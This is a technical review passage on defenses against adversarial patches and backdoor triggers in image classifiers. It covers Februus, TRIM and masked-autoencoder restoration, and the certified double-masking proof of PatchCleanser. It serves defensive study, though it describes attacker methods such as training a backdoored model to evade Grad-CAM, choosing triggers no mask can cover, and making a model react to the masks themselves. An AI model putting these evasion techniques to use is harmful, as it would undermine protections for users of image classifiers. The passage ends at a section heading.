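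On ImageNet, with patches covering 5% to 7% of the picture, *Jujutsu* detected 96.9% of attacked images and recovered the true label for 77.5%, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. SentiNet, an older method, detected 73.0%, with a false alarm rate of 7.7%. The comparison comes from *Jujutsu* itself, which attributes SentiNet's misses to its subtraction step, where a patch that influences several classes can disappear.

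The pasting test detects only attacks that transfer to other images. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested SentiNet on face recognition with attacks that work only for particular people, such as adversarial glasses made for one wearer. SentiNet detected 0.7% of them. A backdoor limited to certain identities should also escape, because the trigger would do nothing on most of the pictures. The test in *Jujutsu* also requires that the attacker want one particular label. Dropping the test to handle attackers who accept any wrong label gave a recovered accuracy of 55% and raised the false alarm rate to 44%.

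Februus and SentiNet both use Grad-CAM, but a defense that works against triggers may not work against patches. *Jujutsu* tested the original Februus code on face images with adversarial patches, after checking that it reproduced the published results for triggers. Recovered accuracy was 0.2%, compared with 37.3% for Jujutsu's own method. The paper concluded that a patch can have less influence than the threshold requires. Februus must still have removed something, presumably part of the face, because it rescales every map to a maximum of 1. A trained-in trigger may dominate the map much more than a patch, which has to exploit features the clean model already responds to.

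### Two scores from a masked autoencoder

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, which a customer of an online service does not have. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses only the labels that the service returns. Its defense relies on a masked autoencoder, a publicly available network trained to reconstruct pictures with large parts missing. The autoencoder divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and can often restore a recognisable scene when 75% of them are hidden.

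The defense hides random sets of squares, restores them, and gives each of the 196 squares two scores for how likely it is to contain a trigger. The image score measures how much the restored square differs from the original. If the hidden squares cover a yellow sticker on a stop sign, a network restores them from the rest of the sign, so the sticker should disappear and the difference should be large. This score doesn't use the suspect classifier. It also doesn't require an unusual texture, so it could find a plain sticker that an entropy detector such as Jedi would miss.

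A square's label score is the share of all masks that both hide the square and change the label. If a trigger fills one square and the label changes exactly when a mask hides that square, the trigger's square scores 0.75, the share of masks that hide it. Any other square scores about 0.56, the share of masks that hide both it and the trigger. If the trigger fills four squares and any one of them is enough to activate the backdoor, the label changes only when a mask hides all four. The scores then fall to about 0.31 for the trigger squares and 0.23 for the rest. The label score therefore works best for small triggers, as Sun and colleagues note, while the image score works best for large or complex ones.

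Because these differences are small and the masks are random, the first scores are noisy. The defense refines them by assuming that a trigger is usually one connected shape. It takes the most suspicious squares and hides half of them, favouring squares with high scores and squares next to ones it has already picked. If the restored image gets a new label, the defense raises the scores of the hidden half and lowers the scores of the other half by the same amount. If the label stays the same, the changes are reversed. Ten rounds are usually enough to make the trigger stand out.

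Finally, the defense averages the two scores and restores the image at five thresholds, never hiding more than a quarter of it. It merges the five results into one image and sends that to the classifier. Using several thresholds means that no single one has to suit every trigger. In the team's comparison on backdoored models, the method recovered many more triggered images than standard double masking did.

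### TRIM

TRIM, which *Beyond Small Patches* introduced in September 2026, also needs only labels, but it tests actual objects and shapes, while Sun and colleagues use a fixed grid. It uses Segment Anything to divide the image into segments. It discards tiny segments, as well as any that cover more than 25% of the image, which are probably the main object or the background. It then repaints each remaining segment separately and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the segment as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the marked segments together in the original image and returns the new prediction.

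To save time, TRIM stores its results for the segments it has tested. A separate network describes each segment as a list of numbers, and if a new segment is similar enough to an old one, TRIM reuses the earlier result. After 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, it had to repaint only 10% of segments. However, if TRIM once labels a trigger as harmless, it may skip the same trigger in later images.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent. The triggers in the first five rows were 3 × 3 pixels, on images 32 pixels wide.

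| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 97.17 → 3.30 | 91.29 → 87.22 |
| Blended into the image | 100.00 → 6.13 | 90.98 → 87.87 |
| Simulated physical patch | 99.99 → 4.70 | 93.72 → 84.50 |
| Planted without changing any training labels | 99.01 → 1.16 | 92.03 → 82.53 |
| Varying appearance or position | 93.53 → 3.56 | 91.41 → 87.01 |
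| Two triggers in one image | 91.56 → 3.45 | 89.73 → 84.13 |
| Several scattered pieces | 88.21 → 2.03 | 86.45 → 84.56 |
| Different for every image | 98.12 → 16.34 | 90.56 → 86.03 |

Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, much more than in the Februus tests. Larger triggers were easier to remove. For a fixed square of 7 × 7 pixels, the attack success rate after the defense was 0.55%.

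Results were similar on ImageNet-10, a collection of larger photographs, with an average attack success rate of 5.06% after the defense. One of the five attacks in that average had a success rate of only 10.46% without any defense, about what random guessing among ten classes would give, so its drop to 5.90% is not good evidence for TRIM. The paper leaves recovered accuracy out of its tables and charts it for only four of the attacks.

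Triggers that differ for every image were the hardest case, partly because stored verdicts help little when the pattern never repeats. *Beyond Small Patches* also acknowledges a problem with combined triggers. If either of two stickers is enough to produce the label "speed limit", repainting only one doesn't change the label, so TRIM marks neither. The two-trigger result in the table shows that this doesn't always happen, but it could still happen if an attacker designs the triggers to be redundant.

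TRIM's speed depends on how it repaints. Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, took 5.87 seconds per repainting, while a simple method that spreads the surrounding colours inwards took 0.02 seconds. The paper recommends the simple method for small images and does not describe TRIM as a real-time defense in general.

### Patch detectors with many thresholds

Two defenses against adversarial patches from 2025 also examine the model's internal responses, but near the start of the network. *SpaNN* adds up the responses of the first convolutional layer at each position. At each of 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the maximum, it counts the positions that remain and the clusters they form, and measures how spread out the clusters are. A patch tends to produce a dense group of strong responses, so these numbers change differently as the threshold rises than they do in a clean image. A small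 network trained on examples of patches learns to recognise the difference.

The advantage of this approach is clearest when an attack uses several patches. On ImageNet, *SpaNN* correctly classified 96.7% of images as attacked or clean when the attack used one patch, and 97.3% when it used four. The accuracy of Themis, an older defense with a fixed threshold and a window sized for one patch, fell from 97.7% to 57.8%. *SpaNN* was also about as accurate when patches failed to fool the classifier as when they succeeded, because it does not rely on a change in the predicted label.

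*SpaNN* only detects attacks. *Saliuitl*, by Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, adds a way to recover the label. When its detector flags an image, the defense repaints the positions with the strongest responses, then lowers the threshold and repaints more until the label changes or the next step would cover half the image. On ImageNet this undid 88.7% of successful attacks with one patch and 84.4% with four, while changing under 1% of correct predictions on clean images. The recovery rate was only 50.7% for triangular patches, and the researchers suspect this is because the network's filters are square. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they use the best detection threshold for each type of attack, and a defender would not know the type in advance.

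Neither team tested its detector on backdoor triggers, and there is reason to expect worse results. An adversarial patch has to push a clean network towards the wrong label, which usually requires strong responses starting in the first layers. A backdoored network can learn the link between a yellow square and "speed limit" in its later layers, so the square may not cause an unusual response in the first layer. In this respect, the two detectors are closer to pixel-based defenses than to Februus.

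### Can a backdoored model hide its trigger?

Februus takes its heat map from the suspect model, so an attacker who controls training could try to make the model respond to the trigger without the heat map highlighting it.

Doan and colleagues tried this on Belgian traffic signs. With mild pressure on the heat map, Februus still found the trigger. Strong pressure made the model less accurate and the trigger less effective. It also lowered the model's average confidence to below 20%, which a buyer would probably notice. Disturbing the rest of the image during the attack could also mislead Grad-CAM, but only when the disturbance was so large that the model stopped responding to the trigger.

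The corresponding test in *Jujutsu* had a similar result. Patches optimised to look less important succeeded in 4.9% of cases on average, against 99% for ordinary patches on an undefended model. But producing one such patch took about 18 days, and to make this feasible the team trained on 200 images instead of the 2,000 used for their ordinary attack. An attacker with more computing power might do better. In both cases, the team that built the defense also ran the test, and local gradient smoothing passed its own team's test before Chiang and colleagues broke it.

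Defenses that use only the model's predicted labels have a more reliable signal than those that use gradient heat maps. A network's gradients don't have to reflect what drives its predictions, so an attacker may one day find a way to change the heat map without weakening the trigger. But a backdoored model has to classify clean images correctly, or the buyer will reject it. If a defense removes the whole trigger and repaints the gap well, the result is close to a clean image, so the model has to classify it correctly too, and the attacker can't train this behavior away without exposing the backdoor. He can still make the whole trigger harder to remove, for example by using several triggers that each work alone.

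### When harmless regions change the label

A changed label does not prove that the covered region was an attack. Covering a small bird's head in a clean photograph may also change the label, because it removes what the model needed to recognise the bird. Li and colleagues tried removing the most influential region and checking how far the original label fell in the model's ranking. The drop was often large for both clean and attacked images, particularly when the region covered most of the main object.

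The speed at which the label drops is a more useful difference. In tests for the TaintRadar detector, removing the most influential pixels 100 at a time made the original label drop faster on attacked images than on clean ones. This is because a patch concentrates its influence in one small area, whereas the evidence for a cat, for example, is spread over its ears, tail and fur. TaintRadar therefore narrows down the region before removing it. It finds the labels that gain most when the first region is removed, maps the area that was suppressing each of them, and keeps only the part that all these areas share. A patch suppresses many labels from one place, while in a clean image different parts of the object tend to suppress different labels. TaintRadar detected more than 93% of patch attacks on ordinary scenes, with a false alarm rate of 6%. It detected over 73% of face attacks that work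 only on particular people.

Februus and TRIM have no comparable test and rely on repainting to limit the damage. TRIM's size limit also helps. About 2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded when the limit was 20% to 30% of the image, compared with 8.5% when there was no limit. A limit of 10% raised the rate to 7.5%, presumably because TRIM skipped segments that contained the trigger. But the limit doesn't protect a small segment that the model needs, such as the bird's head.

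### Triggers without a small region to remove

These defenses can still work when a trigger is split into pieces. Februus reduced the success rate of a trigger with several pieces from 100% to 0.32%, and TRIM did nearly as well against scattered triggers. TRIM can disable a scattered trigger by removing only some of its pieces, if the rest are too weak to work without them.

Size is a bigger problem, because a large trigger leaves the generative network less of the real picture to repaint from. When Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on German traffic signs to a quarter of the image, Februus still reduced the attack success rate to 1.93%. But accuracy on the repainted images began to decline once the note covered more than 14% of the image, and it fell to 80.61% at the largest size.

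A trigger that covers the whole picture, such as a faint pattern over every pixel, leaves no clean area from which to repaint the image. A heat map may still have a peak, but removing that area leaves most of the pattern in place. Sun and colleagues limit their method to local triggers for this reason. For other triggers, they suggest transforming the entire image first, for instance by blurring it. A stronger blur is more likely to disable the trigger, but it also removes more of the detail the classifier needs.

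## How does double masking guarantee a correct label?

Double masking, the method behind PatchCleanser, covers one part of the image after another until it has tried every place where a patch could be, and then compares the resulting labels. It doesn't need to locate the patch, whereas a defense that searches for one may mask the wrong place and leave the attack intact. For many images, Xiang and colleagues can prove that double masking gives the true label whatever the patch looks like. The proof requires a classifier that still recognises the image with any two of those parts covered.

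### Covering every location

A square patch 32 pixels wide can occupy 193 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, or 37,249 positions in all. Trying a separate mask for each would take far too long, but a mask wider than the patch can hide it in many positions, so a few dozen masks are enough. They form a covering mask set, meaning that for every allowed patch, at least one mask hides it completely.

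Xiang and colleagues place equal masks at regular steps across the image. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per axis, the step s and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first formula divides the n − p + 1 possible patch positions among k masks, and the second makes each mask wide enough for its share. A mask that begins at pixel i hides every patch that begins between i and i + m − p, which is m − p + 1 positions. To leave no gap before the next mask, this number must be at least s, and p + s − 1 is the smallest width that achieves it.

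With six positions per axis, s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Along each axis, the first five masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132, and the sixth starts at 160 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

| Mask begins at pixel | 0 | 33 | 66 | 99 | 132 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides patches that begin at | 0–32 | 33–65 | 66–98 | 99–131 | 132–164 | 160–192 |

The same positions apply vertically, so the full set has 36 masks. Each one hides about 8% of the image.

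### Two rounds and three exits

In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. The next step depends on whether the labels agree.

1. **Agreement.** If all 36 labels are the same, the defense returns that label. This is the usual outcome for a clean image.
2. **A confirmed dissenter.** If the labels differ, the defense examines each mask whose label is not the most common one. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results repeat the dissenting label, the defense returns it. Otherwise it discards that mask and tries the next dissenter.
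3. **The majority.** If no dissenter passes the test, the defense returns the most common label from the first round.

The second round works because a mask that hides the whole patch leaves an ordinary picture with a piece missing, and hiding another piece should rarely change the label. If the first mask leaves some of the patch visible, one of the second masks will hide the rest and probably change the label.

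Suppose an attacker puts a 32-pixel patch on a picture of a stop sign to make the model predict "speed limit". The patch's top left corner is at row 100, column 40. Only the mask that begins at row 99, column 33 hides the patch completely. The mask that begins at row 66, column 33 hides all but the bottom two rows. In the first round, the model might predict "stop" with the mask that hides the whole patch, "yield" with the mask that leaves two rows visible, and "speed limit" with the other 34 masks.

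The defense now tests the two masks whose labels differed from the majority. It keeps the "yield" mask in place and adds a second mask at each position in turn. When the second mask is at row 99, column 33, it covers the last two rows of the patch and the label changes to "stop", so the defense discards "yield". The "stop" mask already covers the whole patch, and the classifier predicts "stop" all 36 times. The defense returns "stop", although 34 of the 36 labels in the first round were "speed limit". The process takes at most 36 + 2 × 36 = 108 runs of the classifier.

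### The proof

Let F be the classifier, x the clean image, x′ the attacked image and y the true label. Each mask now holds 0 where it hides the image and 1 elsewhere. Two-mask correctness is the condition that

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in the mask set.

The two masks can be the same one, so the condition also requires the right label under every single mask.

The theorem states that if the mask set is covering and the classifier has two-mask correctness on x, the defense returns y for every allowed x′. To prove it, let c be a mask that hides the whole patch. The two images differ only inside the patch, so x′ ⊙ c = x ⊙ c, and they remain identical if the defense adds another mask to both. The classifier therefore predicts y whenever c is one of the masks, and none of the three exits can give a wrong label:

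- **Agreement.** One of the 36 matching labels comes from c and is y, so all of them are y.
- **A confirmed dissenter.** One of the second masks is c, and with c in place the label is y. Since all 36 labels match, the dissenting label is y too.
- **The majority.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. Then c would be a dissenter, because its label is y. Every second mask added to c would also give y, so the defense would already have returned y at the second exit. It can only reach the third exit if the majority label is y.

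The argument does not depend on what the patch contains, so it also covers adaptive attacks. It applies to any fixed classifier, regardless of training, although a tampered model creates other problems.

To certify an image, the defender checks two-mask correctness on the clean version. The order of the masks doesn't matter, so there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases where both masks are the same. A wrong label on any of these 666 masked images prevents certification.

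### Why the check needs two masks

Even though one mask can remove the patch, it isn't enough for the classifier to be right under every single mask. For example, an imaginary road sign displays its speed limit twice, on two small panels far apart, and a patch can cover one of them. A classifier could read both "30 30" and "80 80" correctly under any single mask, because one panel always stays visible.

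Suppose the defense receives an image that shows "80 30". It could be a 30 sign with a patch on the left panel or an 80 sign with a patch on the right. No defense can return the right label in both cases, so no valid method can certify both signs. Two-mask correctness does not certify both, because two masks can hide both panels and leave no number visible to the classifier.

### Results in 2022 and the certificates before them

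The first certificate for patches, by Chiang and colleagues, required so much computation to train that it worked only for small models and images. Later methods restricted how much of the image could influence each part of the network. Each position in a network's last feature grid responds to a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. ResNet-50's is 483 pixels wide, larger than the whole image, so even a small patch can affect most positions. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses networks such as BagNet, with a receptive field of 17 pixels. If the positions are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most ⌈(32 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 6 of them along each axis.

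For each class, PatchGuard removes the block of positions with the strongest evidence for that class and adds up the rest. If an attacker packs a lot of evidence for "speed limit" into the patch, PatchGuard therefore removes it. The wrong class can't end up with more evidence than it has outside the patch, and the certificate holds if the true class is sure to have more than that. However, PatchGuard relies on a network that sees only small pieces of the picture at a time, which makes it much less accurate, even without an attack.

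PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so it could use the best ones available. The table compares the two on ImageNet, in percent. Clean accuracy is measured with the masks that protect against a patch covering 2% of the image.

| | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
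| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

When PatchCleanser appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, its best certified accuracy against a 2% patch was higher than the *clean* accuracy of any earlier certified defense. It lowered the vision transformer's own clean accuracy by less than one percentage point from the undefended 84.8%.

Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with real patches. An attack with 100 optimisation steps at one random position left the defended model with 77.2% accuracy. Doubling the steps and trying ten positions lowered accuracy to 69.9%, still above the certified accuracy of 63.6% on the same images.

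Certified accuracy varied widely between classes, with 100% for hamsters and 4% for screens. Larger objects were generally easier to certify because two masks are less likely to hide them completely.

### Reducing the cost

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 17 for the vision transformer alone. Using fewer masks makes it faster, but each mask must be larger. Two positions per axis give four masks, each 128 pixels wide and covering a third of the image. This reduced the time to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy to 44.3%, while clean accuracy fell only to 82.7%.

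Double masking needs the most model runs when many masks give a label that differs from the majority, because the number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant, challenger masking, that needs fewer runs. It takes two masks with different labels, applies both at once, and discards a mask whose label changes when the other is added. If the model has two-mask correctness, the mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because adding any other mask still gives the true label. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. The certificate is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because the variant accepts a minority label on less evidence.

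Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to do without the second round. They arrange the masks so that every possible patch is hidden not once but k times. A mask of width M hides a patch of width p completely if the patch's centre is within the middle M − p pixels of the mask. Placing these middle zones side by side covers the image once, and overlapping them covers it several times. To cover an image of width L k = a × b times, they need

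N = ⌈aL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL / (M − p)⌉ masks.

If the labels disagree, CertMask returns one that occurs exactly k times, on the reasoning that k masks have removed the patch. If there is none, it returns the most common label.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, so this method takes less than checking every pair from a mask set of the same size. However, for a 2% patch on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues used 48-pixel masks and k = 3 × 2 = 6, which by their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. That is more than the 666 masked images PatchCleanser needs in the worst case, and the 36 it usually needs for a clean image.

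They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% in this setting, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But their four theorems are about how many masks it takes to cover a patch, and none proves that the vote returns the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch completely and give "stop", and a seventh hides all but a sliver of it and also gives "stop". "Stop" now occurs seven times instead of six, so the defense returns the majority label, "speed limit". The sign with two panels shows a more basic problem, which is that checking clean images under one mask at a time cannot prove that the defense will recover the label. The two accuracies are therefore not comparable.

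### Training for missing pieces

A classifier can be very accurate on clean images and still fail the check on nearly all of them. On photographs of house numbers, PatchCleanser with a normally trained ResNet had 96.6% clean accuracy but only 0.9% certified accuracy. Training the network on images with two randomly placed squares missing, a technique called Cutout, raised certified accuracy to 65.3% without lowering clean accuracy.

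Random squares often leave the important parts of the picture visible. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead train the classifier on the masks it handles worst. Testing all 666 mask combinations for each image would be too slow, so they find the worst single mask first and then the worst mask to add to it. This takes 71 runs of the classifier per image, and a version that starts with larger masks takes 26. With the faster version, certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 3% patch rose from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%.

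Traffic signs are a particularly hard case because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. In November 2026, Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. For a small network with normal training, masks at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, but the four masks over the centre caused error rates of 50% to 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit images received a certificate.

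Mask-aware training hides parts of every training image with two masks from the defense's own set. Half the time, it picks the first mask from the 16 nearest the centre. The defense and the certification check stay the same, so the theorem still applies. The figures in the table are percentages.

| | Small network, normal | Small network, mask-aware | ResNet-50, normal | ResNet-50, mask-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
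| Certified accuracy | 1.7 | 53.5 | 4.8 | 60.0 |
| Clean accuracy with defense | 93.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 93.7 |
| Accuracy on attacked images, no defense | 76.1 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 80.7 |
| Accuracy on attacked images with defense | 72.8 | 80.9 | 74.6 | 85.7 |

With normal training, PatchCleanser made the results on attacked images slightly worse because the classifier misread so many masked signs, but mask-aware training reversed this. The attacks in the last two rows targeted the undefended model, so a patch designed against the defense could lower accuracy further, though not below the certified figure. Saxena and colleagues trained each model once and used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain.

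### Several labels and robot actions

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) applies double masking to pictures that contain more than one object. It treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a dog in the picture, and applies double masking to each. One run of the classifier answers every question for a masked image, so the amount of computation hardly rises with the number of labels.

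Certifying each label separately can be too pessimistic. In one PatchDEMUX example, a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels can be certified on its own. A patch at the bottom left could hide the dog and the bicycle from the classifier, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. A single patch can't be in both places, so by tracking where each label is vulnerable, PatchDEMUX can certify that the classifier will find at least one of the three labels.

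On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of objects, the defense lowered average precision on clean images from 91.1 to 85.3. Certified average precision against a 2% patch was 41.8 with separate certificates and 44.9 with the location method. It was 56.0 on the simpler PASCAL VOC collection. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap on MS-COCO to small objects, which a mask can hide completely.

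*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends double masking to robots that choose movements from camera images. Movements are continuous, so two masked images rarely produce exactly the same one. The defense therefore accepts a movement if adding any second mask changes it by no more than a set tolerance, which is based on how much masks change the robot's movements when there is no attack. The certificate guarantees that the movement is close to one computed with the patch hidden, but guaranteeing that the robot completes its task requires a further condition.

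### Limits on the patch

The proof fails if no mask in the set covers the whole patch. In the example with 64-pixel masks, a patch 33 pixels wide that begins at pixel 32 extends one pixel beyond the first mask and begins one pixel before the second. The patch's shape matters as well as its area, because a strip one pixel high across the whole image has 224 pixels, compared with 1,024 in the 32-by-32 patch, but is too wide for any 64-pixel mask to cover.

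A defender can allow for larger patches, but certified accuracy falls. Masks designed for a patch 64 pixels wide gave a certified accuracy of 46.1% on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues also designed six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On a sample of 500 images, these gave a certified accuracy of 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches of the same area.

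Several patches are harder still to defend against. Removing two patches takes two masks instead of one, and the certificate has to hold under any four masks. With a set of 36 masks, this means 66,711 different combinations instead of 666. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

### Certificates for pictures without labels

A user with a new picture has no true label to check against, but can use the label that the classifier gives the unmasked picture. If the classifier gives all 666 masked copies that same label, the theorem guarantees that the defense gives it to every image that differs from this one by a single patch. If someone has added a patch to the picture, the original is one of those images, so the defense would give it the same label. The user then knows that a patch has not changed the label, though the label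 may still be wrong.

But *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an image passes this check before an attack and a patch then fools the classifier, the attacked image always fails the check. The classifier gives the attacker's label to the unmasked image and the original label to the copy whose mask hides the patch. PatchCleanser can still return the right label, but the user receives no certificate for it.

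MRCert solves this by treating the two cases differently. If the picture fails the two-mask test, the defense looks for one mask that restores a stable label, then checks whether that label stays the same under any three further masks. The extra masks are necessary because the proof must cover every image one patch away from the attacked picture, and some of those images contain two patches. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.1% for attacked pictures with 16-pixel-wide patches, which cover about 0.5% of the image. PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, could not certify any of these pictures.

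## Does double masking work on a backdoored model?

The theorem behind double masking does not depend on how the classifier was trained, so it also applies to backdoored models. If such a model classifies a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no trigger that fits under one mask can change the defense's output label. In the most direct experiment so far, however, the models failed to meet this condition on most images, and 55% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 images succeeded despite the defense.

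### From patches to triggers

The certificate for a clean image covers every image that differs from it only inside one allowed region, including an image with a trigger in that region. The certificate holds even though the attacker chose the model's weights with the trigger in mind, because the check runs on the finished weights.

Suppose a backdoored model labels any stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit", but labels one clean stop sign "stop" under all 666 combinations of masks. The attacker puts the square on that sign. One of the 36 masks hides the square completely, so the masked image is identical to the clean sign under the same mask. The model therefore predicts "stop", and still does when any second mask is added. The defense returns "stop", even though the model predicts "speed limit" under most of the other masks, which leave the square visible. The backdoor is still in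 the weights and would still work on the model without the defense.

This is a deduction from the theorem, but Xiang and colleagues consider only attackers who act after training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a related remark in 2020 about certified models in general. Some triggers have the same effect as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on many different images. They reason that a model certified as robust to such changes also resists the equivalent triggers. The certificates they cite include the patch certificate by Chiang and colleagues.

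Double masking can't help against a semantic trigger, which is a feature that some unmodified pictures already have, such as a car in a rare colour. The attacker adds nothing to the picture that a mask could remove. Physical triggers, such as a real Post-it note, are less of a problem. Many certificates limit the total change to the pixels, and a real note could exceed that limit. The patch certificate allows any content inside the patch region, so it covers the note as long as the note and its shadow stay inside that region.

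The certificate also doesn't depend on a heat map, which an attacker can manipulate. In tests by Doan and colleagues, strong pressure to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM made the backdoor less effective. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had more success with an ImageNet model by adding a training penalty that made the heat map for a triggered image resemble the one for a normal image. The backdoor still worked on 99.97% of triggered images, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

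### What the user has to check

The two-mask check needs clean images with trustworthy labels. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user already holds back such images to measure accuracy, so she could use them for this check. She should run it herself, because a supplier who plants backdoors could also report a false certified accuracy.

Her images also have to resemble the ones the model will process in use. A certified accuracy of 60% measured on 2,000 randomly chosen images has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. But if all the images show signs in daylight, she can learn little from them about a model that the attacker trained to behave differently at night.

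If the images are representative and the trigger fits under one mask, certified accuracy limits the attack success rate. The defense recovers the true label of every certified image, so if certified accuracy is 60% on images outside the target class, the attack succeeds on at most 40% of them. The attacker decides what the model responds to, so they can easily avoid this limit by choosing a trigger that no single mask covers, such as a thin strip across the whole picture or a few pixels in each corner.

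The weights must also stay the same after the check. Gao and colleagues list flipping memory bits in a deployed model as a way to insert a backdoor, and this would invalidate every certificate.

A more subtle problem is a model that reacts to the masks themselves. Xiang and colleagues mention that masks could change the meaning of an image for a classifier whose task is to recognise masks. They suggest using coloured masks and training the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. An attacker could create a similar problem on purpose. For example, he could train the model to answer "speed limit" whenever it sees two black squares:

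1. On a clean stop sign, every single mask gives "stop". The 36 labels agree, so the defense returns "stop" and clean accuracy looks normal.
2. On a sign with the trigger, the mask that hides the trigger gives "stop", but adding a second mask creates two black squares and changes the label to "speed limit".
3. The defense discards "stop" and returns the majority label, "speed limit".

The attack therefore works despite the defense. But the certification check applies the same pairs of masks to the clean sign, and the model also labels most of those masked images "speed limit", so the sign gets no certificate. The check can't issue a false certificate in this case, because it tests exactly the masked images the proof relies on.

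The user could make such an attack harder by choosing the colour of the masks after she receives the model. The proof would also hold if she repainted the masked areas, provided that the repainting is deterministic and uses only pixels outside the masks. Two pictures that differ only under the masks would still be identical after repainting. She would have to use the same colour or repainting method in the check and in the defense.

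Certified accuracy doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, though. The normally trained traffic-sign models of Saxena and colleagues had no backdoor, but their certified accuracy was below 5%. A model with high certified accuracy may still contain a backdoor, but small triggers will rarely get past the defense.

### A test on six image collections

Sun and colleagues compared double masking with Februus and their own masked autoencoder on backdoored models. They put triggers into 10% of the training images and trained each model until its clean accuracy and attack success rate were both high.

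For CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, they trained a ResNet18 from scratch, with white or coloured squares 1 to 3 pixels wide as triggers. They repeated each test 14 times with different target labels or starting weights. For faces of 170 people and three subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes, they used a pretrained ResNet50 and repeated each test six times. These triggers were icons 15 pixels wide, plus small coloured squares on ImageNet.

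Double masking was tested in its plain form and in a variant that uses a majority vote when the labels disagree. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then recovered accuracy, in percent. The autoencoder is the larger of the two tested.

| Images | No defense | Plain double masking | Majority variant | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 / 0.9 | 89.9 / 43.9 | 57.6 / 86.1 | 92.7 / 91.1 |
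| Traffic signs | 98.5 / 1.4 | 95.0 / 10.0 | 11–14 / 80.8 | 98.4 / 96.0 |
| Faces | 95.5 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 43.0 | 50.7 / 94.7 | 92.9 / 91.8 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 / 9.7 | 84.5 / 58.0 | 62.0 / 80.8 | 83.9 / 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 / 0.5 | 79.6 / 45.7 | 54.1 / 79.3 | 72.6 / 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 / 0.2 | 78.9 / 43.4 | 52.1 / 78.0 | 69.5 / 73.9 |

Plain double masking lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to 55.0%. It did much worse on traffic signs, where attacks using a white square 3 pixels wide still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The choice of network made only a modest difference, with recovered accuracy on faces between 36% and 43% for three networks.

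The majority variant reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.9%, but more than a third of all clean images lost their correct label. It was unusable on traffic signs, where clean accuracy was 11% to 14% in tests with three of the triggers.

The autoencoder had the best balance on the first four datasets. But with 50 and 100 classes, it lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for plain double masking. The autoencoder's accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, perhaps because it repaints harmless parts of the image when there is no trigger.

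Februus recovered the true label for 91.0% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, 73.9% on traffic signs and 89.4% on faces. But it lowered clean accuracy on faces to 63.1%, whereas Doan and colleagues reported almost no loss on their own face data. Sun and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with newer versions because the original did not suit their deeper networks. They also chose the best of three thresholds for every test, an advantage a real user would not have. They left Februus out of the ImageNet tests because its developers had not released a repainting network for those images.

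### Why the second round failed

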